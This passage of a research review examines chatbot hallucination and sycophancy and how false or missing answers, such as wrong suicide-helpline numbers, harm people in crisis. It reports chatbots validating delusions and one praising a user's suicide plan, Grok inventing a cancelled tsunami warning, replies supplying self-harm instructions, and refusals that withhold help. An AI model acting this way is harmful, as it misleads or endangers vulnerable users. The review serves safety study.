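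That classification is right about the effect of this user's words, but it may miss an effect of training. Training may have made the model favor comforting answers whatever the user says, and the test counts all of the resulting errors in e0. The tester can look for this bias by sorting the errors on neutral prompts by direction. If far more of them are falsely reassuring than falsely alarming, ignorance alone is an unlikely explanation. The tester also has to make sure that the prompt is neutral, which "This is just stress, isn't it?" is not, because it shows which answer the user hopes for.

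Other answers can be sycophantic without containing anything false. Suppose the man with the tablets says he wants to stop taking them, and the chatbot lists their real side effects but leaves out the risk of relapse. A test that counts only false statements would score the reply as correct. The tester has to compare it with the chatbot's reply to a neutral question about the tablets. If only the neutral question gets a reply that mentions relapse, the omission is sycophantic.

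An invented citation that supports the user's view can involve both hallucination and sycophancy. The tester can ask for studies on the subject without taking a side, then for studies supporting the opposite view. If the model invents references every time, it would have fabricated something whatever the user believed, and the user's belief only determined which view the fake study supported. If it invents them only when a user wants support for a view, sycophancy or obedience caused the fabrication as well. Naboulsi's results on requests for citations make obedience a serious possibility.

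A false statement in role-play needn't be a fault. If a character in a story claims to be a spirit, the claim isn't a hallucination, because it isn't presented as fact. If the user stops treating the story as fiction, a tester can ask the model directly, outside the story, whether the claim is true, once in the same conversation and once in a new one. If the answer is no both times, the user has mistaken fiction for fact, though the chatbot may still have failed to detect this. If the answer is no only in the new conversation, the earlier exchange has changed what the model will assert.

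### The argument that they are one fault

Some researchers think the distinction is superficial. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu et al., 2026) argues that hallucination and sycophancy have the same mathematical structure. In its model, an AI system learns an oversimplified picture of what earns reward, such as one that treats agreement as correctness. The system takes the best actions according to that picture, and the resulting feedback seems to confirm it. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen et al., 2025) proposes a common cause, which it calls over-compliance. On this account, a model invents an answer because it is expected to answer, much as a sycophantic model agrees because it is expected to agree.

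Hallucination and sycophancy may share a cause, since post-training can reward both guessing and agreeing. But over-compliance only explains why ChatGPT answered Holmen instead of declining, not why it said he was a murderer. Kalai and colleagues also argue that errors arise from pretraining, before anyone has rewarded the model for pleasing people. And two faults can have the same mathematical form but need different remedies. If hallucination and sycophancy were a single fault in practice, changing one should reliably change the other, and in the persona experiment it didn't.

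### What happens when researchers intervene inside the network

Researchers can look for a shared cause more directly by changing a model's internal activity. One method takes the difference between the model's average activity when it shows a trait and when it doesn't. Adding this difference to the model's activity should strengthen the trait, and subtracting it should weaken the trait. Anthropic's "Persona Vectors" work (2025) found such directions for traits including sycophancy and used them to monitor and alter a model's behaviour, as *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) describes.

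The result depends on how researchers define hallucination. *Steering at the Source* (2026), which extracts its own persona vectors, defines it as fabricating facts "in order to appear more knowledgeable, confident, or authoritative". That definition includes a wish to impress, so a vector extracted with it could overlap with sycophancy even if chatbots give most wrong phone numbers for other reasons.

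The strongest evidence for a shared cause comes from Gao and colleagues. They asked a model each trivia question ten times and kept 1,000 questions that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong, which screened out errors due to chance. They then found that the activity of fewer than one in a thousand of the network's individual units, called neurons, was enough to predict the wrong answers. In the largest Gemma model they tested, these "H-Neurons" identified false trivia answers with 84% accuracy, compared with 65% for the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

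Next the researchers turned the neurons up or down. Turning them up generally made models more likely to accept false premises and to drop a right answer when a user objected, so neurons found by studying hallucination also affected sycophancy. It also made models more likely to follow harmful instructions, which suggests a general readiness to comply more than a special link between the two faults. In the smallest model, though, sycophancy rose and then fell as the neurons were turned up further. Che and Li's objection applies here too, because tripling a neuron's activity may push the network into states it never reaches in ordinary use.

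Later work has narrowed the claim. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested such neurons in six subject areas, including law, finance and science. Detectors scored 0.78 within one area but only 0.56 when moved to another, where chance would give 0.5. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, confirmed that the neurons predict errors but found that 19 of the 22 they selected had close substitutes elsewhere in the network. Switching off the selected neurons in a small Gemma model lowered its accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%. This suggests that switching them off is a poor way to remove hallucination, although the scoring may have counted extra refusals as errors.

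Other interventions have changed sycophancy with little effect on factual judgement. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) examined attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information from one word to another. In twelve models, many of the same heads were active when a model judged a false statement and when a user pressed it to accept one. Silencing these shared heads in Gemma 2 2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while accuracy at judging statements went from 69% to 70%. Pandey concludes that these models register the error and agree anyway. If so, this sycophancy differs from a wrong guess at a phone number, where the model has no right answer to override. But judging a finished statement is easier than producing a fact, so the experiment doesn't show that silencing the heads would leave hallucination unchanged.

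In *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering*, Tripathi, Neupane and colleagues (2026) tried to control hallucination and sycophancy separately. They scored how well each control worked without disturbing the other, from 0 to 100. A small medical model scored 79 and a larger general one scored 50, so the controls interfered with each other in the larger model. Their labels are a bigger problem, because in a typical "hallucination" prompt the user wrongly insists that a patient's record lists a different hospital department. A model that gives in is following the user's false belief, so both halves of the experiment largely test sycophancy.

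Sycophancy may not be a single thing. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) could strengthen or weaken agreement with false claims without affecting praise, and could change praise without affecting agreement. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found that agreeing about facts and agreeing about opinions used nearly the same internal direction in a Gemma model but unrelated directions in a Llama model. These differences between models make a universal shared cause seem unlikely. A partial overlap, in a general readiness to comply, fits the results better.

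### Why one conversation seldom settles it

A transcript of a real conversation shows only one of the three versions of the question. If a user said that his tablets were poison and the chatbot agreed, we can't tell how it would have answered a neutral question. The answer may also be due to chance, since identical prompts can produce different answers, as *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) points out. Dohnány and colleagues found in simulated conversations that paranoia in either party increased it in the other, so by the fiftieth message of a long exchange there may be no independent belief left to remove.

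Reruns could still provide strong evidence of whether the false answer depended on the user's belief. An investigator would need the logged prompts, the same model version and settings, the company's hidden instructions to the model, and any information the model had stored about the user. If the logged prompt produces the false statement in 60 runs out of 100, and the same prompt without the user's belief produces it in 15, then at most 15 of the 60 false answers would have occurred without the belief. The chance that the original answer depended on the belief is therefore at least 75%. Ten runs of each prompt would be too few for a reliable estimate, and rare errors require even more runs. If a model gives a particular out-of-service helpline number 2% of the time, there is a 36% chance that the number won't appear in 50 reruns.

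A belief is hard to remove from a long conversation because every later message responded to it. A better approach is to ask the disputed question neutrally in copies of the conversation that end at successive points, so that the probes don't affect what follows. This would show roughly when the model began to assert the falsehood, and the log would show whether the user had suggested it by then. If the chatbot introduced the claim before the user hinted at it, sycophancy can't explain where the claim came from, though it may explain why it persisted.

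Usually only the company can properly test whether hallucination or sycophancy caused a false answer. Families and courts may have the transcript, but not the hidden instructions or the original model, which the company may have changed or withdrawn by the time anyone asks. A correct answer from a newer model would be little evidence of what caused the original error.

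## Why people in crisis act on false answers

A false answer does harm only if the person reads it, believes it, doesn't check it, and then acts on it or, if it was reassuring, fails to act. The woman who asked for a helpline number could have avoided harm at any of these steps. She might have overlooked the number in a long reply, doubted it because it had too few digits, or checked it on the helpline's own site. Even after reaching a dead line, she might have tried another number.

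Researchers know more about whether people believe and check answers than about what people do next. Most participants in their experiments were calm volunteers answering questions somebody else had chosen, so the results don't transfer directly to a crisis.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 Americans to estimate the chance that a model's answer was right. Each person saw 40 answers to trivia or difficult multiple-choice questions. The models had got between 50% and 63% of the questions right. In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations, and their estimates barely separated right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.59 to 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. The models' internal probabilities, which readers never see, scored 0.75 to 0.78.

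Doubting the model didn't help much either. On the multiple-choice questions, 82% of participants' own answers matched the model's. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. The same difficulty arises in medicine. *What's the Difference?* (2026) points out that lay people aren't trained to weigh one diagnosis against another, so they have few ways to check a recommendation on their own.

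In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 questions from an online forum where doctors reply to patients, had GPT-3 answer them, and asked four physicians to grade its answers. The physicians' grades put 44% of the answers in a low-accuracy group. In one experiment, 96 lay people rated a mixture of AI and doctors' answers without knowing who had written them. They judged 95% of the accurate AI answers, 87% of the low-accuracy AI answers and 81% of the doctors' answers to be valid. They were about equally inclined to follow all three kinds of advice.

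The doctors' answers were informal forum posts, some with typing errors, and participants found them harder to understand, which weakens the comparison with the AI answers. "Low accuracy" also included answers that most of the physicians had graded "maybe", so some were doubtful rather than false. The comparison between the two groups of AI answers is more useful, and there low accuracy did little to reduce an answer's credibility. GPT-3 is an old model, but newer models write at least as fluently when they are wrong.

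### Length, warmth and wording

Readers who can't judge the content of an answer often rely on how it sounds. In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. People were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in bare answers of about nine words. The extra text didn't help them spot errors, at which they scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare answers. A wrong helpline number might likewise seem more credible if the reply also gave opening hours and described what happens when someone calls.

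A friendly tone can have a similar effect. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that was wrong on half of them. Some participants saw answers that opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis, while others saw the same content in a neutral style. When the chatbot was wrong, the warm style roughly doubled the odds that a participant agreed with it, though that estimate is imprecise and the warm style didn't clearly reduce the number of correct answers. Sycophancy can't explain the effect, because the chatbot's first answer was the same whatever the participant thought. Ibrahim and colleagues found that training models to be warm makes them err more often, and this experiment suggests that warmth can also make people more willing to accept the errors.

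The words that introduce an answer can matter even more. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer after different opening phrases, in a simulated trivia task that didn't use real model answers.

| Words before the answer | How often people relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
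| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

People relied on answers phrased as "I would answer it's" about two thirds of the time, even though the phrase makes no claim to certainty. It seems that people will trust a model that doesn't sound especially confident, as long as it doesn't express doubt.

Expressions of doubt have a smaller effect when the answer comes with more to read. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested 404 people on eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants also saw responses, with links, from a fictional AI search engine that was wrong on half the questions. For one group, half of the responses included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but". When the AI was wrong, this group answered correctly 52% of the time if it expressed doubt and 44% if it didn't. People without the AI answered 65% of the same questions correctly. Impersonal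 wording, such as "There is uncertainty, but", had a weaker effect overall.

Wording that expresses doubt is most useful on answers that are likely to be wrong. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence. In those cases, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers didn't improve because they still didn't know the right ones. Similarly, telling the woman that a helpline number may be wrong helps her only if she has another way to find the right number.

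Some ways of showing uncertainty can make people agree with a model more or check its answers less. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested three displays on 192 people with degrees but no medical job. Shading the words that the model was unsure of raised agreement with its answers from 67% to 73%. A diagram of the uncertainty in each reasoning step cut the share of questions on which people clicked a link from 56% to 32%, and web searches fell from 34% to 25%. The researchers suggest that the diagram made people feel able to judge the answer without looking elsewhere. None of the displays, including a single score for the whole answer, made people more accurate. General disclaimers, which a later section covers, are even less useful for identifying which answer to doubt.

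### Whether people check

People are less likely to search for an answer when they already have one in front of them. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people without the AI used their own internet searches for 93% of their answers, compared with 19% for people who saw AI responses that expressed no doubt. When the AI was wrong, seeing these responses reduced the share of correct answers to 33%, from 65% without AI.

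Correct AI answers raised accuracy from 78% to 89%. On these figures, access to the AI would improve average accuracy if it was wrong less than a quarter of the time. Today's models may well be wrong less often than that on ordinary medical questions. But the average gain doesn't help someone who gets a false answer and would have found the right one alone.

Checking also seems to depend more on the person than on the answer. Yazan and colleagues recorded the pages visited by 199 participants, of whom 82 consulted ordinary websites on all six questions and 63 on none. People who trusted chatbots more checked less, but whether the chatbot was right had no detectable effect on checking. Visiting ordinary websites didn't predict better answers, though the researchers had chosen questions on which the web is misleading. A helpline number should be easier to verify, if the person thinks to check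 it.

Putting the tools for checking next to the answer is not enough either. Participants in the study by Villavicencio and colleagues had links and a search panel on the same screen, but those who saw no uncertainty display still accepted about half of the wrong answers.

Records of real conversations show a similar reluctance. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) examined 489,283 exchanges between users and chatbots. When users replied to a checkable claim, they visibly questioned or disputed it 28.7% of the time. About 32% of the chatbots' answers invoked some authority, such as research or experts, but only 1.3% contained a written web address. The saved records may have lost some links that users saw on screen.

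These records don't show checks that people made elsewhere. They also leave out anyone who read an answer and didn't write back, as the woman might have done when she went to dial the number. The study also counts asking the chatbot "Are you sure?" as a check, even though that means asking the same system that made the error.

### From belief to action

Someone who doubts an answer can decide not to act on it, but AI advice makes people less willing to withhold judgment. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, choosing questions that their AI model almost always got wrong. Participants could decline to answer. In the first experiment, people declined 36% of the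 questions without AI, but only 6% when they could consult it. In another, access to the AI raised average confidence from 30 to 76, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%.

The researchers then paid people ten cents for each right answer and took away ten cents for each wrong one. When they reminded participants of this before every question, the share of questions declined rose from 2% to 8% with AI and from 32% to 41% without it. People also consulted the AI less and got more answers right. Higher stakes therefore made people somewhat more cautious, though a ten-cent stake is weak evidence of how they behave when a life is at risk. In the last experiment, participants saw the advice without asking for it and the effect was just as strong, so a model that guesses instead of abstaining can evidently stop its users from abstaining too.

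People in crisis often first test an answer by acting on it. The woman learns that the number is wrong when she dials it, which gives her a chance to look for another. But if a chatbot falsely reassures a man that his chest pain is only stress and he stays at home, he may not discover the mistake until he gets worse. None of the experiments above followed people making real medical decisions, so they can't show how often this happens.

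### What acute distress changes

It would be unethical to give false answers to people in a suicidal crisis to see what they do, so the effect of distress on whether people check answers is mostly inferred. Only the role of time pressure has some experimental support. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) describes a pathology task with 28 participants in which a measure of reliance on AI advice rose from 0.49 to 0.55 under time pressure. Marcoccia and colleagues describe experiments by Shaw and Nave (2026) in which people who consulted a faulty AI became less accurate but more confident. Neither time pressure nor payment for accuracy removed the effect.

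Distress probably also makes people less able to check answers. Checking a number means doubting it, thinking of another source, finding that source and comparing the two. Panic, lack of sleep, an overdose or psychosis could interrupt any of these steps. Clinicians often describe how thinking narrows in a suicidal crisis, making it hard to see more than one or two options. This narrowing probably makes checking less likely, but the reliance experiments didn't measure that effect.

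People in crisis may also be alone, with nobody to tell them that an answer sounds wrong. The psychiatrist Ragy Girgis suggests that the chatbot may partly take the place of another person. In Craig's *Your Chatbot Is a Terrible Therapist. Here's Why* (2026), he argues that people give more weight to information from acquaintances than from other sources, and that they do the same with a chatbot that talks like a person. His explanation is based on what he sees as a clinician, and he offers it mainly to account for delusions rather than belief in wrong facts.

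A failed attempt to get help may do further damage if the person takes it as proof that no help exists. This reading is more natural the more she trusts the chatbot. Suppose she believes with probability p that her country has a helpline, and thinks that chatbots get such numbers wrong with probability w. If a correct number always connects and a made-up one never does, then after reaching a dead line her belief should be

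p × w / (p × w + 1 − p)

If she starts out 90% sure and thinks that chatbots get 30% of numbers wrong, the dead line lowers her belief to 73%, and she has good reason to try again. If she thinks they get only 5% wrong, her belief falls to 31%. If despair had already lowered her starting belief to 50%, the same 5% error rate would leave it at about 5%. These figures are invented, and nobody does this calculation in a crisis, but it shows how misplaced trust and hopelessness can make one wrong number look like evidence about the whole world.

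Distress may not always make people check less. A frightened parent may consult every source available, and someone with paranoid beliefs may distrust a correct answer. Kim and colleagues also caution that people may treat questions about their own symptoms differently from questions in a study. There is the strongest reason to expect less checking when someone is alone, has little time and has only one answer to go on.

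### How the path differs for validation

A false statement can harm someone in one turn, even if they had no previous belief about the matter. The people who answered questions about films had no reason to want the uniform to be a particular colour, yet they adopted the AI's answers and felt sure of them. Validation has to start from a belief, feeling or wish that the person already has. Craig describes how researchers at Columbia University wrote to ChatGPT as a woman convinced that a clone had replaced her husband. ChatGPT offered to help her "spot the clues", a reply that would make no sense to someone who didn't already suspect a clone.

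Psychiatric Times' *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (2025) collects cases of suicide, self-harm and delusion from news reports and tests, and blames many of them on chatbots' tendency to validate. The report describes its evidence as anecdotal, and some cases don't clearly fit that explanation. In one, ChatGPT persuaded a woman with severe mental illness that her diagnosis was wrong and that she should stop her medication. The summary doesn't mention whether she already doubted the diagnosis, so ChatGPT may have affirmed a belief she held or given her a new one.

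The two paths also offer different chances to prevent harm. A person who has just read a wrong phone number has no attachment to it, so one reliable source is usually enough to correct it. Someone whose belief a chatbot has validated already found the idea credible, and may reject a correction from a doctor or a relative. But other people have time to notice and step in when a belief grows over weeks, whereas the woman's exchange about the helpline could be over in two messages.

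## Wrong helpline numbers and missing safety advice

Someone who asks a chatbot for a suicide helpline can fail to get a working number in at least five ways, and only some of them involve hallucination.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Type of fault |
|---|---|---|
| Number for another country | The helpline is real but doesn't serve the user | Hallucination if the reply presents the number as local, otherwise omission |
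| Invented number | The number never belonged to the helpline | Hallucination |
| Outdated number | The number used to be right | Hallucination if the reply presents it as current |
| No number | The reply leaves the helpline out | Omission |
| Refusal | The chatbot declines to respond | Omission, unless the reply offers another route to help |

None of the five is validation, so a developer who tested only for sycophancy would miss them all.

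### Numbers for the wrong country

Chatbots tested outside the United States often give American numbers. In *Chatbots are struggling with suicide hotline numbers*, Hart (2025) describes a test he ran from London for The Verge. He told each chatbot that he was struggling and having thoughts of hurting himself, and asked for a crisis line number. ChatGPT and Gemini immediately gave correct British numbers, and suitable local ones when he made his connection appear to come from another country. Claude, DeepSeek and Character.AI pointed him to American lines, though some added a few international numbers or asked where he was. Earkick and Therachat, two apps that offer therapy-style support, listed only American numbers.

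The chatbots gave suitable local numbers once Hart mentioned that he was in the UK, so the models evidently had the right information. Claude could identify his location when he asked, yet its first reply sent him to an American line. According to its replies, DeepSeek had no access to his location. A chatbot without that access can ask where the user is before it gives a number, as the experts Hart interviewed recommended.

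If a chatbot gives a user in London the American helpline number, 988, the wording determines whether the reply contains a hallucination. "In the US, call 988" is true, but the reply is at fault for leaving out a British number. "Call 988 now" falsely implies that the number will work in London.

A larger study by Wojciech Pichowicz and two colleagues found the same problem. They tested 29 chatbots, 24 intended for mental health care and five general ones, including ChatGPT and Gemini. According to Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis*, they based their messages on a standard scale for assessing suicide risk, and the messages progressed from depression to an imminent overdose. Scienceline's *Mental health chatbots struggle with suicide warning signs, study finds* (2026) reports that 23 of the chatbots suggested emergency care, but 18 of those first gave numbers for another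 country. Even after the researchers gave a location, just over half of the apps provided the right emergency number.

The researchers rated 15 of the 29 chatbots' responses as marginal, 14 as inadequate, and none as adequate, but these grades cover much more than phone numbers. One chatbot answered "I think I will do it" by praising the user's determination, which validates a plan for suicide, and correcting its phone numbers would not fix that.

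Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2026) also report in *Between Help and Harm* that models commonly gave American helplines, although the tests took place outside the United States. The researchers sent each message on its own through a developer interface, so the models had no information about the user's location.

Results like these can go out of date within weeks. Hart first tried Ash, another mental health app, in late October 2025. When he tried it again for his December article, the reply still gave the American number, but a pop-up now showed correct British resources. Nobody seems to have published a full repeat of his test since, so it is unclear how current versions perform.

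### Invented and outdated numbers

The clearest published example of invented helplines comes from Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant. The news site Futurism sent it messages posing as a person threatening suicide. Rufus often offered encouragement and a helpline, but the numbers were frequently wrong. Two that Futurism printed have eleven digits, one too many for an American number without its country code, and calling one of them produced an automated error message. Rufus attributed both to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline, which was renamed the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline in 2022.

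Rufus gave the correct number, 988, in another of Futurism's conversations, but it didn't do so reliably. Amazon told Futurism that it had red-teamed Rufus, or deliberately searched for weaknesses, before the launch. That search either missed the wrong numbers or didn't lead to a fix. Soon after Futurism contacted the company, Rufus began answering many of the same messages with what looked like a fixed text containing the correct number.

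Apps were giving out wrong helpline numbers before today's chatbots existed. The Verge's *Apps don't provide reliable help for suicide prevention* (2019) describes an analysis that found nonfunctioning crisis numbers in six apps. An app with a fixed number shows it to every user, so a single complaint can lead to a correction for everyone. But Rufus gave different wrong numbers in different conversations, and an employee who checked it once might have got the right one.

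Outdated numbers can be less harmful than invented ones. *An Examination of Generative AI Response to Suicide Inquires*, a study of early chatbots, found that Bard and ChatGPT 3.5 gave a suicide hotline number but not 988, while Bing Chat mentioned 988. If the first two gave the longer number that 988 replaced, a caller would still have got through, since that number was still working in December 2025, according to Hart's article. But when a helpline has closed or given up its old number, a caller who is given that number can't get through.

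### Refusals and missing numbers

Meta AI at first refused to respond to Hart. When he removed the mention of self-harm, it gave him helpline numbers for Florida. Meta blamed a technical glitch, and on a later check the chatbot directed him to local help. Grok also refused, but it referred him to the International Association for Suicide Prevention, which lists helplines by country. The companion app Replika did not address what he had told it and chatted about its own name, then gave British resources when he repeated the request.

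Refusals are hard to get right because a safeguard that blocks dangerous information can also block help. In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked five models 30 questions about suicide. They asked each question 100 times through the public website and 100 times through the developer interface, which lacks some of the website's safeguards. On questions clinicians had rated high-risk, the models gave direct answers 48% of the time through the websites and 80% of the time through the developer interface.

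For most of those questions, a direct answer is the dangerous one. But in one of the 30 prompts, a person having suicidal thoughts asked for advice. In a typical direct answer, the chatbot gave a crisis number, while in an indirect one it apologised that it couldn't help with requests related to self-harm and pointed to an outside organisation. A low rate of direct answers is therefore not always a sign of safety. The gap between the websites and the developer interface also matters for smaller apps, because many companies build their products on that interface and may not add their own safeguards.

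Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rate whole replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate), instead of sorting them into direct and indirect. They took 2,046 messages from public mental health datasets and collected three replies to each from five models. The lowest score went to 0.3% of replies from GPT-5 nano and 2.8% from Grok 4 Fast. These rates are low partly because 60% of the messages didn't express a crisis. On messages about self-harm, 17.5% of Grok's replies and 4.8% of Llama 4 Scout's were rated harmful, while GPT-5 nano's rate was below 1.2% in every category.

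Many harmful replies were factually accurate, so removing false statements would not have made them safe. Grok's often began with a brief caution and then gave usable instructions, so adding a helpline would not have been enough either. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports the same mixture in Transluce's tests of newer models, where a single response might urge the user to seek support and still supply the harmful material requested.

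GPT-4o-mini tended to fail in the opposite direction, often apologising that it couldn't provide the help the user needed and suggesting a mental health professional in general terms. Such replies typically scored 3. The scoring model received only text and couldn't check whether a phone number worked, so a reply with a dead number could have scored well.

### How omissions compare with false statements

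In a study reported by KJZZ (2023), early versions of ChatGPT didn't mention any crisis resources in nearly 80% of their answers to questions about addiction, violence, and mental and physical health. Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks* describes a later study that tested 25 chatbots with three invented teenagers who needed help with self-harm, sexual assault or drug use. General assistants failed to refer the teenager to suitable resources in about 25% of conversations, and companion chatbots did worse. The two studies used different questions, so the lower figure is only weak evidence of improvement.

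In the study of Llama 3.3 described earlier, Ni and colleagues counted omissions and hallucinations in the same answers, so the two can be compared directly. Overall, omissions were about twice as common, but the ratio varied by topic. The table shows five of the ten topics.

| Topic | Questions | Answers with a hallucination | Answers with an omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medication | 174 | 10.9% | 13.2% |
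| Finding professional care | 155 | 9.7% | 10.3% |
| Depression | 348 | 7.5% | 18.7% |
| Crisis and suicidality | 163 | 4.3% | 36.2% |
| Other conditions alongside the main one | 189 | 2.6% | 3.7% |

Hallucinations were most common in answers about medication, which have to contain many specific facts. Crisis questions produced only seven hallucinations, so the true rate there could plausibly be from 2% to 9%, but even 9% is far below the omission rate. The hallucination figures combine incorrect clinical statements with invented resources, so they don't show how many answers gave a wrong phone number.

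The omission rate on crisis questions is high partly because the annotators counted missing safety guidance as an omission even when the user hadn't asked for any, and a question about self-harm calls for more guidance than one about insurance. That standard seems right for safety, but it means the model may have been as thorough about suicide as about other subjects, giving the same sort of sympathetic general answer to a question that needed more.

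Ni and colleagues then looked for features of the questions that made failures more likely. Each question had four elements: the user's background, the topic, the situation and the emotional tone. They estimated the risk of failure from three of these, paired each failure with a successful answer whose estimated risk was nearly the same, and checked whether the two questions differed in the fourth.

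Only the situation made a clear difference, while background, topic and tone showed no statistically significant differences. In 135 matched pairs, descriptions of the situation that led to omissions averaged 21.6 words, compared with 12.9 for the others. They were also harder to read and more often left it unclear whom a pronoun referred to. In 76 pairs for hallucinations, the descriptions that led to hallucinations averaged 21.9 words, compared with 17.1 for the others.

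The result for topic is puzzling, because omissions were about three times as common on crisis questions as on all other questions (36% against 11%). The matching method may explain this, since it discards failures that have no close counterpart. The comparison of situations kept only about half of the 273 omissions, and the comparison of topics may have lost many of the crisis cases. The paper's summary also lists emotional tone as a cause, but the evidence for that comes from less direct analyses. In one of these, GPT-4o rated pairs of near-identical questions, which existed for only 66 of the omissions.

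Another limitation is that GPT-4o wrote the study's prompts from lists of features, although some of the situations came from real support forums. People in distress may well write longer, less clear messages, in which case the study would understate omissions. Tests of other chatbots suggest this is a real risk. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that six major models mostly avoided dangerous answers about suicide but had trouble when the risk was subtle or emerged over a long conversation. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* found that the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI weakened as conversations went on.

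Ni and colleagues argue that omissions are harder for users to notice, since an answer can be coherent and kind but lack the advice it needed. Someone who is given no number has no failed call to warn them that the answer was inadequate, and may conclude from a calm reply that the situation isn't urgent. However, a wrong number can use up the person's only attempt to call.

Reducing omissions can also produce more hallucinations. Suppose a chatbot gives a helpline number in 60 of every 100 crisis replies, and one in ten of those numbers is wrong. If its developer trains it to give a number in every reply and the error rate stays the same, the correct numbers rise from 54 to 90 and the wrong ones from 6 to 10. The change is probably worth making, but the developer can avoid most of the extra errors by taking the numbers from a verified directory.

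### False information during a disaster

Unlike a helpline number, which may stay the same for years, an evacuation order can change within the hour. On 29 July 2025, a magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Russia's Pacific coast set off tsunami warnings around the ocean. That evening, Grok wrote on X that the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center had cancelled Hawaii's warning at 3.23 pm after data showed no significant waves, and that Hawaii was safe. According to The Star's *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information* (2025), authorities had issued the warning at 2.43 pm and kept it in force until after 10.30 pm. The waves had not yet arrived at 3.23 pm.

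Grok's statement was a hallucination that gave a precise time and a reason, and claimed a real agency as its source. Four minutes later, Grok correctly told another user that evacuations were under way. The answers could have differed because of chance, the material Grok retrieved or the wording of the questions. Sycophancy might have played a part if the first user had asked hopefully whether the danger was over, but the error can be explained without it.

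People also complained about false safety information in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. One critic added "+ai" to a search to make a summary appear, so that example doesn't show what an ordinary search would have produced. Google replied that its search results update quickly as new information appears and that they now included a dedicated alert for the tsunami.

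The danger passed without major damage, and there is no evidence that anyone stayed on the coast because of a chatbot. The error could still have reached many people because Grok's replies on X are public.

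## False medical information and false reassurance

False medical information can lead someone to do something harmful, such as stopping a drug they need. False reassurance tells a person that it is safe to wait when it isn't, and does harm by keeping them from seeking care. Researchers study false reassurance by testing triage, the decision about how urgently someone needs care.

### A test of ChatGPT Health

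OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it for their paper *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). Clinicians wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood tests. The researchers sent each version 16 times, varying the patient's race and sex, whether something made it hard to get care, and whether the message included an opinion such as "My friend said it's nothing serious".

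ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department. Three physicians had already chosen one right level for half the cases and two acceptable neighbouring levels for the other half.

ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies (52%). The 64 responses covered only two conditions, worsening asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. ChatGPT Health never under-rated the urgency in a separate set of 128 responses about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, so the 52% is not a general rate for emergencies.

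The model's explanations suggest that it had the relevant facts. In one asthma case, its explanation mentioned the patient's slightly high carbon dioxide, an early sign of failing breathing, but discounted it because he could still speak in full sentences.

Half of the messages contained no opinion about how serious the problem was, which also allows a rough check for sycophancy. ChatGPT Health under-rated the asthma cases in 28 of 32 responses. Even if all 16 messages with an opinion led to errors, at least 12 of the 16 without one did too, so most of these errors didn't depend on the user's opinion. Opinions mattered more in borderline cases, where the recommendation shifted 13% of the time with an opinion and 3% without. Just over half of these shifts were towards less urgent care, though nearly all the recommendations given after an opinion remained medically acceptable.

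The researchers also recorded when a "Help is available" banner appeared with a link to the 988 crisis line. It appeared in only 4 of the 14 cases involving suicidal thoughts, and in none of the 160 responses to the other 10. For one 27-year-old, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only his symptoms, but in none when it also listed normal blood results, which had no bearing on his risk. The banner appeared more reliably for a patient who had not thought of a method than for patients who had. A missing banner is an omission, and it can accompany sound advice. ChatGPT Health always told the 27-year-old to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, which the physicians considered acceptable.

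### What the 52% measures

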